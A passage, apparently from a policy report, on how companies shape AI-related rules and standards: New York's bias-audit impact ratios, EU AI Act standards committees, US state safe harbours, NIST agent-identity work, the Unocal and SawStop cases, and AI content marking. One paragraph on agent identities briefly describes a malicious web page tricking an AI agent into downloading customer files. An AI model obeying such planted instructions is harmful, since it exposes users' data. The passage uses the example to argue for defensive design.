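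But the median formula checks only one possible pass mark. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, illustrated the weakness with two groups whose scores follow bell curves centred on 50. In one version, the first group's scores have a standard deviation of 2, so they cluster tightly around 50, while the second group's have a standard deviation of 18. The average formula gives 50 ÷ 50 = 1. Half of each group scores above 50, so the median formula gives 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. Both results suggest perfect equality, but other pass marks give very different ones:

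| Pass mark | First group passing | Second group passing | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Almost 100% | 71% | 0.71, for the second group |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | Almost none | 29% | Almost 0, for the first group |

A score of 60 is five standard deviations above the first group's average but only about 0.56 above the second's. If an employer interviewed only people who scored above 60, it would see almost nobody from the first group, but its published audit could still show a perfect ratio.

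Real groups seldom differ this much. Filippi and colleagues also examined scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that tested ten models and used 50 as its pass mark. They made 20 comparisons, one by sex and one by ethnicity for each model. In four of them, the ratios calculated with the median formula and with the actual pass mark fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group. In three of those four, only the actual pass mark showed possible bias. The two methods usually agreed in this company's data, but the median formula missed some serious differences.

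The researchers proposed two alternatives that use every possible pass mark. One is the average impact ratio, and the other is the share of pass marks at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Suppose a group's ratios at five pass marks are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.74, and three of the five ratios reach 0.8, a share of 0.6. Both results are below the researchers' suggested minimum of 0.8. Pass marks that no employer would choose can distort the results unless the auditor gives them less weight.

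The researchers work for Holistic AI, which sells bias audits and was helping companies prepare for Local Law 144. In its comment letter, the company called the median formula a notable improvement over using the average, but asked the department to consider other metrics and linked to its own open-source library. A more complicated metric could bring work to firms with specialists. But anyone can check the mathematics, and companies with other interests found the same flaw. The job site Indeed gave an example in which the ratio was 0.955 at the median and 0.214 at a pass mark of 70. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, a professional body, also warned that the formula doesn't account for the pass marks employers use.

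Indeed proposed auditing tools at the pass marks that employers use or suppliers recommend. This is probably the best of the proposals, because it measures what happens to applicants. Credo AI suggested checking the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, and said this would be easy with the same data. The department kept only the median.

None of these metrics shows whether a tool chooses good workers. Chen observed that an employer could hire by tossing a coin and show no bias. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, asked the department to make auditors check whether tools work, but the final rule does not require this. Her team had found that Crystal, a personality-prediction tool, often gave different profiles for the same résumé depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text.

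### When audit firms and civil society agreed

BABL AI and CDT both wanted outside auditors, applicant numbers and broader coverage. They got the first two but not broader coverage, which probably mattered most to job applicants and to audit firms' sales. Their agreement was evidently not enough to persuade the department on coverage. As with the AI Action Plan, it also doesn't show whose letter mattered when a request succeeded.

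The agreement is more useful for judging whether a request served the public. CDT had no audits to sell, so its support for outside auditors makes it less likely that the clause only benefited audit firms. BABL AI also asked for applicant numbers, which would earn it little or no extra income. A stricter rule on shared audits could have brought audit firms many more customers, but BABL AI welcomed the department's compromise, while CDT asked for tighter limits. This pattern fits a firm that cared about the quality of audits and also had a commercial interest in them.

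The agreement between an audit firm and an advocacy group did not include most of the people the law is meant to protect. Stoyanovich complained that software suppliers, employers and would-be auditors had dominated the discussion, while job seekers had hardly been heard. CDT supported requiring an independent auditor and wanted to improve the law's audits and notices, but thought they would not ensure accountability.

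### Published audits and enforcement

ADP had asked for at least 180 days between the final rule and enforcement, but enforcement began on July 5, 2023, about three months after the rule was final. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the three tests. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance". One of the researchers, Jacob Metcalf, had already taken a side by signing the Data & Society letter, which warned that the definition was too narrow, but the count is simple to check.

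So few audits were published that the backlog Indeed feared probably never formed. Audit firms had got the clause they wanted on who could do audits, but it was worth much less to them because so few employers appeared to need an audit or were willing to publish one.

The department's enforcement was also weak, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in the two years after enforcement began. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the department properly.

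A complaint-based system works poorly for this law because applicants often don't know that software has scored them. If an employer wrongly decides its tool is exempt, it publishes no audit and sends no notice, so applicants have little reason to complain. Broader coverage would have reduced this problem, but the department would still have needed to ask employers how they use their tools.

In July 2026 the city's rules website still listed the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), as adopted and in effect since July 5, 2023.

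## How privately written standards become binding

New York City officials wrote the formula for the impact ratio into a public rule, and anyone can read the comment letters on it. Many AI laws instead leave such details to technical standards, which committees of engineers and other specialists usually write outside government. A standard might explain how to check training data for errors or which records to keep. It is voluntary until a government, a court or a customer attaches consequences to following it.

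### Four legal routes

The most direct way to make a privately written standard binding is to cite it in a rule, so that everyone the rule covers must follow it. Colorado's August draft cited version 2.2 of the web accessibility guidelines.

A safe harbour lets a company choose whether to follow a standard, but protects it from liability if it does. A presumption of conformity works similarly. The law states a general duty, and regulators assume that a company following a named standard has met it.

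Governments can also put a standard into their contracts. The US Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information to follow a NIST security publication. The publication doesn't bind a company that never sells to the department.

| Route | Company that follows the standard | Company that uses another method |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in a rule | Has met that part of the rule | Breaks the rule |
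| Safe harbour | Has a defence if someone takes it to court | Has no special defence, but may have obeyed the law |
| Presumption of conformity | Is presumed to comply | Must show that its method meets the law |
| Public contract | Can bid | Usually cannot bid |

The three optional routes can still leave companies with little choice. Suppose a law requires hiring software to be accurate and presumes that software tested under a certain standard is accurate enough. The standard test costs €60,000. A company with a better test of its own might spend the same on testing and another €100,000 on lawyers and experts to convince a regulator. Most companies would therefore use the standard test, which a committee chose, even though the law itself requires only accuracy.

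### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

European product-safety laws have used presumptions of conformity since 1985. These laws set "essential requirements", and European standards bodies work out the technical details. The AI Act extends this approach to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. It issued an amended request in 2025. The two bodies gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021.

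Experts in the committee's working groups write the drafts. Each finished draft goes to a public enquiry, the nearest equivalent to an American comment period. Anyone from a CEN-CENELEC member country can comment, even if they don't belong to a national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee works through the comments, and the national bodies vote on the text.

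European Commission officials follow this work closely but do not write the standards. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers, who explain the law to the experts but have no vote. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements.

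Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act, including whether the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins only then. The European Parliament and member states can object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

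The Commission can therefore refuse a standard, but it says it cannot interfere with the technical content if the text meets the legal requirements. Refusing is also harder when companies are waiting for a standard and a legal deadline is close, so a committee that delivers late may get a weaker text accepted. There is no evidence that this has happened under the AI Act.

The first AI Act standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and the presumption took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard covers how an AI provider organises its work, including documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) ties it mainly to Article 17 of the Act, on quality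 management systems. A company that follows the standard must still show by other means that its software is accurate enough and that people can oversee it properly.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

EN 18286 might have been a copy of an existing international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, which the international bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. An expert who worked on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that large American technology companies had pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. According to the group's *Bias baked in* (2025), a Microsoft employee edited both the international and the European text.

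The main objection was that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. For example, a bank could lower its own risk by buying insurance against discrimination claims without making its lending software any fairer. The Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable for Article 17.

JTC 21 then went through the international text line by line to decide what to keep. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its sources suspected that large companies had wanted the delay, but it offers no direct evidence of this. The companies may simply have wanted one management system for every country, which would be cheaper for them. They did not get that single system, so the Commission's review evidently limits what industry can achieve through the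 committee.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as members. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The group could not confirm every person's membership, and people who want to advertise their expertise may be more likely to mention their committee work on LinkedIn.

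The European Commission largely accepted this account at first. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry still supplied most of the participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200 but had no official breakdown. It also said that the committee had far more experts from civil society than committees working on other product-safety laws did.

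A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a questionnaire launched in March 2025. The Commission said the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that only members can use, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or how they were classified.

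Both counts could be roughly right if the questionnaire treated many consultants as independents, since corporations alone made up only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. Much then depends on whom the consultants work for, but they do not have to declare their clients publicly. Some of the Observatory's sources said that large companies paid consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies had no office.

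Headcounts are also a poor measure of who does the work. One national AI committee had many more members on paper, but an officer said that about 20 people followed its work and at most five wrote standards. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it when drafting starts, and others must then argue for changes to the company's text. Wagner and colleagues found the same advantage at the EPA, where one company supplied a complete draft regulation.

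National bodies hold the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One anonymous expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. They had to present their national body's agreed position, but the head of a delegation also helps to shape it.

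Smaller organisations have some influence too. The EU funds four groups to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work, though none can vote. The small-business group leads the working group on quality and risk management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that experts from the consumer group, ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

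### The timetable as of December 2026

JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025. The Commission's amended request moved it to August 2026, the month when the main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin, as a Council of the EU timeline shows. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC told the committee to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available in the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

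The EU then postponed the duties themselves. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and took effect on July 27, less than a week before the August deadline. The new dates below come from the National Law Review and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring or credit software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
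| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

According to the amending law's preamble, compliance was more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment systems the Act requires. The standards committee was therefore only part of the cause. Even so, its slow work helped give companies another 12 to 16 months to comply and helped delay protections for job applicants and borrowers by the same period. Companies that sit on such a committee can thus benefit from its delays without intending them.

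The Commission had proposed to start the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The final law sets fixed dates instead. This removes one reason to delay the committee's work, since the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. Companies could still ask for another postponement, however.

Late standards could also bring money to compliance vendors. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer of such a product can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or Commission specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. EN 18286 covers none of these requirements because it deals with Article 17, which is in a different part of the Act. If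 neither the other standards nor Commission specifications are available in August 2028, these manufacturers will have to pay outside assessors.

### If the standards fail

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver texts that do not comply with the request or deal adequately with fundamental rights. The Commission can do this only if no suitable standard is already cited in the Official Journal or expected there within a reasonable time. A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as it would from following a cited standard, while one that doesn't must justify its own method as at least equivalent.

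The Omnibus left this power unchanged, and the amended Act gives the Commission a similar fallback for rules on marking AI-made content. In February 2026, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not plan to write common specifications for high-risk systems. It preferred to fill the gaps with guidance and to reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

Common specifications would make a public body directly responsible for the text, and everyone could read them for free. But producing a usable test method takes much more effort than reviewing a draft, so the Commission might have to ask the same industry experts for help. The power to adopt common specifications is probably most useful as a threat, and the Commission weakened that threat by announcing that it had no plans to adopt any.

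### NIST and ISO frameworks as a defence in American states

American states have mostly used existing frameworks instead of commissioning new ones. They most often use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a free guide from 2023 that groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is a government agency, but the framework is voluntary and companies helped shape it through workshops and comments.

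Ohio set a precedent for this in cybersecurity. Under a 2018 law, a company sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one from NIST or ISO.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given a company a defence if it found and fixed a violation through testing, internal review or feedback it had encouraged, and otherwise complied with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The law's 2026 replacement dropped the risk-management programmes for which companies would have used these frameworks.

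Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Adopting a framework is not enough on its own. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety plans, but does not require them to follow any particular standard.

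These defences reward companies for looking for problems, which they might otherwise avoid for fear of creating evidence against themselves. They also make it hard to know what counts as compliance. In its framework, NIST asks companies to measure and manage risks, but it sets no level that an AI system must reach and does not certify anyone. A court would have to decide whether a company had substantially complied with a guide that was not written as a test.

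ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to use as proof because outside firms can certify a company against it. The certificate shows that the company has a system for managing AI, not that any one product is safe or fair. Colorado's legislators accepted the standard as part of a defence, but the Commission later found it unsuitable for the AI Act. The two decisions are compatible because Colorado used the standard to judge whether a company had been careful, while the Commission had to decide whether it covered a specific legal duty. If a company buys one certificate for both markets, it may prove much less in Europe.

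Industry letters have asked for more protection of this kind, including TechNet's to the White House and the US Chamber of Commerce's in Colorado. The Chamber wanted compliance with California's rules to count, which would have given another state's regulation the same role as a standard. Such protection can spare a company duplicate paperwork, but its value to the public depends on whether the borrowed standard or regulation covers the same people and harms as the law that relies on it.

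### NIST's work on AI agents

NIST's request for information on agent security, which closed in March 2026, was part of a larger programme. In February the agency announced an AI agent standards initiative to support industry-led standards, shared open-source protocols and security research. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling what they may do, and took comments until early April.

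If an employee asks an agent to book a hotel and the agent logs in to the company's systems with the employee's password, it can do anything the employee can, and the records show only the employee's name. If a malicious web page then tricks the agent into downloading customer files, investigators may not be able to tell who or what took them. An agent with its own identity could have permission only to book hotels, and the company could cancel that permission without locking out the employee.

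The vendors that proposed identities for AI agents to NIST could earn more as the number of agents grows. Under Okta's proposal, a company would probably register each agent with an identity service, which might charge by the number of identities. GoDaddy's naming service would give businesses another use for internet domains. An open protocol would let competitors offer either service, but the choice of protocol would still favor some suppliers over others.

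NIST cannot make most companies adopt the resulting standard, but Wallsten and Lam expect courts, insurers and government buyers to give it force. Federal law and White House policy already encourage agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, and large suppliers might build agencies' requirements into the products they sell to all customers. Because a binding rule might never follow, a vendor that disliked a competitor's design would have its best chance to object while NIST was still seeking public input.

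### The case for relying on standards

Supporters of privately written standards argue that legislators cannot write detailed engineering rules well, and that people who build AI systems know which tests are practical. Critics accept some of this. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that laws would become even more complex if they had to contain all the technical details. She objected to private organisations making decisions about fundamental rights, but not to their settling technical questions.

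Standards can also, in principle, be quicker to revise than laws, but the first harmonised standard under the AI Act took slightly longer to produce than the Act itself. The Act took a little over three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to publication in the Official Journal in July 2024. The standard was requested in May 2023 and cited in October 2026. Standards for high-risk AI are unusually hard to write because they deal with rights as well as safety, so later revisions may go faster.

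Compatibility across borders is a stronger argument. A company that sells the same medical software in Germany, Japan and Canada would save money if one set of tests satisfied all three countries. Smaller exporters could benefit too, since they are less able to afford a separate compliance team for each market. European bodies already use many international standards. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted from the IEC.

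Reusing international standards in this way can also carry over decisions from committees where European consumer and worker groups have less access. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at seven international AI standards that JTC 21 was considering and that had a named editor, and found that corporate employees had edited six of them. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that Europe can refuse an unsuitable text, but someone has to notice the problem and spend months arguing about it.

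### Costs, access and value judgements

Taking part in standards work takes far more money and time than sending a comment letter. Members usually pay fees to a national body and cover their own travel, and the work can last for years. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. The Commission gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million, but this money must cover all their standards work, not only AI.

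Small companies face the same problem. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They found that companies did not take part in standardisation on equal terms. One of the researchers heads a company that tests AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the finding fits the Commission's evaluation, which listed the length and cost of the process as obstacles for the groups the Commission funds.

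Access to the text is a separate problem, because standards bodies fund their work partly by selling the finished documents, and they keep drafts confidential. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose, on request, standards it has cited in the Official Journal, and these now include EN 18286. A rejected job applicant should therefore be able to see the quality-management standard that the maker of the hiring software claims to follow.

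Drafts, minutes and lists of participants remain closed. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to these documents. Under the Commission's reading, people gain a right to the text only when it is too late to change it, unless they commented during the public enquiry. Even with the text, they cannot see who proposed a clause, which they could see in New York's docket.

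Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy and about industry's role. On November 25, 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and concluded that it properly reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Ombudsman did not decide whether private committees should be writing the standards.

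Writing these standards involves some moral choices. The AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but it doesn't set a number. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women. An engineer can measure the gap and estimate the cost of closing it, but how large a gap women should have to accept is a moral question.

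Committees often avoid that question by prescribing steps instead of results. A standard might require a company to test for bias, record what it finds and consider a remedy. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, said that this focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, warned that a company could complete every step and still sell a harmful system. Setting a numerical limit would create a different problem, because an unelected committee would then be openly making the moral choice. The Commission responds that experts in fundamental rights take part and that it can reject the result. This is a real safeguard, but it leaves officials to correct a choice that legislators avoided.

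### Safety practices and voluntary standards

Companies can also influence oversight before anyone asks them for a standard. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), which Tran and colleagues cite, that companies can use AI safety practices to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. For example, a developer might publish its own tests for dangerous capabilities and persuade others to adopt them. When a government considers regulation, officials find a working system with experts and a vocabulary, and may endorse it instead of writing their own rules.

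The argument resembles Edelman's account of how employers' own procedures came to count as evidence of compliance with civil rights law. The mechanism is plausible, but that does not show that the tests are bad or that companies developed them to avoid regulation. Some safety tests detect real dangers, and a government that ignored them would start with less knowledge.

If a company that fails its own test can change the threshold or release the model anyway, the test gives the public little protection, however good the science is. A legislature could adopt the same test, put someone else in charge of the threshold and penalise failure. Companies that support the test as a voluntary standard but oppose it as a legal duty would then have to explain why it shouldn't be enforced. They may have a good reason, such as that the test is too unreliable to justify a fine, but that would also be a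 reason not to grant a safe harbour to companies that pass it.

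## When a rule fixes one technical approach

A rule can tie an industry to one technology without naming any product. American officials faced this problem with gasoline and table saws long before they wrote rules on AI. In each case, a company that took part in the rulemaking held patents that competitors would have struggled to avoid.

### Unocal and California's cleaner gasoline

In 1988 California's legislature told the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to cut pollution from cars, and CARB began writing limits on the composition of gasoline. For the strictest set of limits, it relied on research from oil companies, including Union Oil Company of California (Unocal), and did no studies of its own.

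The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, later accused Unocal of deceiving CARB. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California* (2003), Unocal's scientists worked out in 1990 how eight properties of gasoline affect exhaust fumes. One was T50, the temperature at which half of the fuel has evaporated. Unocal applied for a patent that December. In June 1991 CARB held a workshop on its proposed limits, which did not include T50. Nine days later Unocal showed CARB's staff its results to persuade them that T50 mattered, but did not mention the patent application.

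Unocal at first asked CARB to keep its equations confidential. In August 1991, after CARB had agreed to develop the kind of emissions model Unocal favoured, the company wrote that it considered the data "nonproprietary" and available to anyone who asked. CARB used the equations to set a limit for T50. In November it adopted limits on eight properties, five of which appeared in Unocal's pending patent claims. Unocal then amended the claims to match the rule more closely.

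Unocal kept commenting on the rule and opposed a two-year exemption for small refiners, arguing that it would raise the cost of compliance. An oil industry association had commissioned a cost study for CARB that included royalties on other companies' patents. The study could have included royalties on Unocal's patents if the association had known about them.

Unocal announced its patent in January 1995, almost a year after receiving it. By then refiners had spent heavily on rebuilding their plants, and CARB put the total cost at $2 billion to $5 billion, according to Mondaq's *In re Union Oil Co. of California*. Six refiners sued to overturn the patent and lost. A jury set a royalty of 5.75 cents a gallon, and the refiners paid Unocal $91 million, including legal costs, for five months of sales. The FTC estimated that the same royalty on all of California's summer gasoline would exceed $500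 million a year. Unocal's own expert had testified that drivers would pay 90% of any royalty.

An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint in 2003. American law generally protects companies from competition claims over what they say when petitioning the government, and the judge ruled that this protection covered much of Unocal's conduct. The judge also thought the case depended on patent questions outside the FTC's jurisdiction, according to the FTC's case summary. The full Commission reinstated the charges in 2004, and the case went to trial. Unocal settled in June 2005, before the judge ruled on the evidence. Chevron was buying Unocal for $18 billion at the time. The companies gave up the patents and dropped their lawsuits without admitting a violation, according to the FTC.

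As a result, no court tested the FTC's claim that CARB would have written a different rule if it had known about the patent. T50 may belong in a clean-gasoline rule no matter who owns the research. But CARB could have counted the royalty as a cost, or bargained for a cheap licence, while refiners still had a choice. The comment process did not reveal the patent because Unocal's competitors did not know about it either.

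### The table-saw brake

In 2003, SawStop's founder, Steve Gass, and several associates asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require safer table saws. SawStop owned patents on a brake that detects skin, and it was open about its financial interest. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so touching the blade changes an electrical signal and triggers the brake (ENR, *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*). The user usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

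The CPSC began a rulemaking in 2011 and received about 1,600 comments on its first notice. Its 2017 draft required that a saw cut no more than 3.5 mm into a probe standing in for a finger, according to CPSC (2023). This was a performance standard, so manufacturers could in principle meet it however they liked. But minutes from CPSC (2023) show that a commissioner was still asking in October 2023 whether the draft dictated how manufacturers must comply.

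The commissioner had reason to ask, because in 2017 the US International Trade Commission had barred imports of a Bosch saw for infringing SawStop's patents. The Bosch saw used a different mechanism to pull the blade away from the hand. That July, Tooltechnic Systems bought SawStop and its patents, according to the CPSC. In 2024 SawStop promised to open one key patent to the public if a rule took effect. The promise weakened the objection that the rule would create a monopoly, although SawStop held many other patents and had a long head start.

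Table-saw blades injure about 54,850 Americans each year, and 4,000 of them have amputations, according to National Consumers League figures in Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. ENR reports that the CPSC expected the rule to prevent or lessen more than 49,000 injuries a year. Manufacturers had adopted a voluntary standard for better blade guards, but injuries did not fall between 2010 and 2018. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' association, warned in *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* that prices would more than double and that some companies might stop making saws. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that speaks for small businesses, told the CPSC in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that the agency's analysis of their costs was deficient.

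The CPSC withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025, and said it did not intend to issue a final rule (CPSC (2025)). In the CPSC's announcement of several withdrawals, including this one, its acting chairman said rules that "reduce competition" were no longer a priority. The FTC had recommended rolling back the proposal.

The worry about competition was reasonable, but dropping the rule left people who use saws without its protection. The proceeding lasted 22 years, longer than the usual 20-year term of an American patent. A rule with a later start date, or one that depended on cheap licences, might have protected users without guaranteeing SawStop a market.

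### How an industry gets stuck

An industry can also settle on an inferior method that nobody owns. The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this happens when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, a property called increasing returns. In one of Arthur's examples, people choose between two technologies one after another:

| Earlier adopters of that technology | Value of A to the next adopter | Value of B to the next adopter |
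|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. The second does the same, since A has gained a user and B has none. After 100 people have chosen A, it is worth 20 to the next person. B would have been worth 34 with the same number of users, but with none it is still worth only 4.

Another economist, Paul David, argued in 1985 that this happened with the QWERTY keyboard. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. David cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days.

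Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this account in 1990. They found that the Navy tests were poorly controlled and that Dvorak, who had a patent on the layout, may have helped to run them. A government test in 1956 found no such benefit from retraining. More broadly, they argued that if a better method is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can make money by organising the switch, for example by offering free training. They also argued that very few demonstrably inferior standards have persisted. An old method may also survive because replacing it would cost more than it would save.

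This objection is a useful check on warnings about lock-in, but it assumes that people are free to switch when switching pays, and a rule can stop them. Suppose a company tests its AI system with a method that costs 15 a year. A better method costs 60 to adopt and 5 a year to run, so it saves 10 a year and pays for itself after six years. If a rule still requires the old method, a company that adopts the new one has to run both.

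| | Cost to adopt | Cost per year | Total after 6 years | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method only | 0 | 15 | 90 | 150 |
| Better method only | 60 | 5 | 90 | 110 |
| Both, because the rule requires the old one | 60 | 20 | 180 | 260 |

Running both methods costs 5 a year more than running the old one alone, so the company never gets its 60 back. A supplier of the better method can't profit by organising a switch either, because its customers would still have to pay for the old one. If the rule accepted other methods proven to work as well, and the proof cost 30, the better method would pay for itself after nine years. Whether officials add such a clause depends partly on the next round of comment letters, and suppliers of the old method have a reason to oppose it because they would lose 15 a year for each customer that switched.

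### Marking AI-generated content

Developers have two main ways to mark a picture as AI-made. The first is to attach a signed record of where the picture came from to the file. The record includes a code calculated from the picture, so software can detect changes to either one, but anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot. The second is to hide a watermark in the picture through tiny changes to its pixels. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but detecting it usually takes the developer's own software.

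The leading format for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Google, OpenAI and Meta joined later. The specification is royalty-free, so the founders cannot collect royalties as Unocal did. They can still gain from knowing the format well, selling products that use it and helping to decide how it changes.

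#### California

A 2024 California bill, AB 3211, would have required "imperceptible and maximally indelible watermarks", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). TechCrunch reported in August 2024 that Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI had written in support of an amended version. The bill failed, but another bill, SB 942, became the California AI Transparency Act. It covers AI services with more than a million monthly users and took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

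According to Mondaq's *California's AI Transparency Act (CAITA) May Be Amended*, the Act requires a hidden mark that identifies the company, the AI system and the time of creation, and is "consistent with industry standards". The company must also offer a free tool for detecting its content. The legislature specified what the mark must record but left the method largely to industry.

In 2025 another bill, AB 853, extended the law to large online platforms and camera makers. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) called the bill "premature, misaligned with technical realities". TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2025), sent for a coalition of industry groups, argued that C2PA and similar bodies were still developing standards and that "locking in rigid mandates" could undermine their work. Amendments on September 5 delayed the existing law and removed several duties on platforms and camera makers,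 according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025).

The wording about platforms also changed. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version would have made platforms label any machine-readable data they found about a file's origin. Under the final text, from January 2027 they must look for data that follow "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body" (California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*). This spares platforms from reading every obscure format, and it favours C2PA, the obvious candidate, without naming it.

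Under this clause, a new format faces the same difficulty as B in Arthur's example. Platforms have no duty to read it until it is widely adopted, and developers have little reason to adopt it until platforms read it. TechNet's warning about lock-in was sound, but a clause that refers to industry's own specification can also lock in a method. The letters are not enough to show that industry asked for this wording.

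Companies continued to influence SB 942 after it passed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2026 bill to revise the law in response to stakeholders' feedback had no registered opposition, and TechNet offered to support the bill if legislators amended it.

#### The European code of practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-made content in a way that software can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote a voluntary code on how to do this. They drew on 187 written submissions and published two drafts before the final text. Only registered participants and observers could send written comments on the second draft, according to the European Commission (2026).

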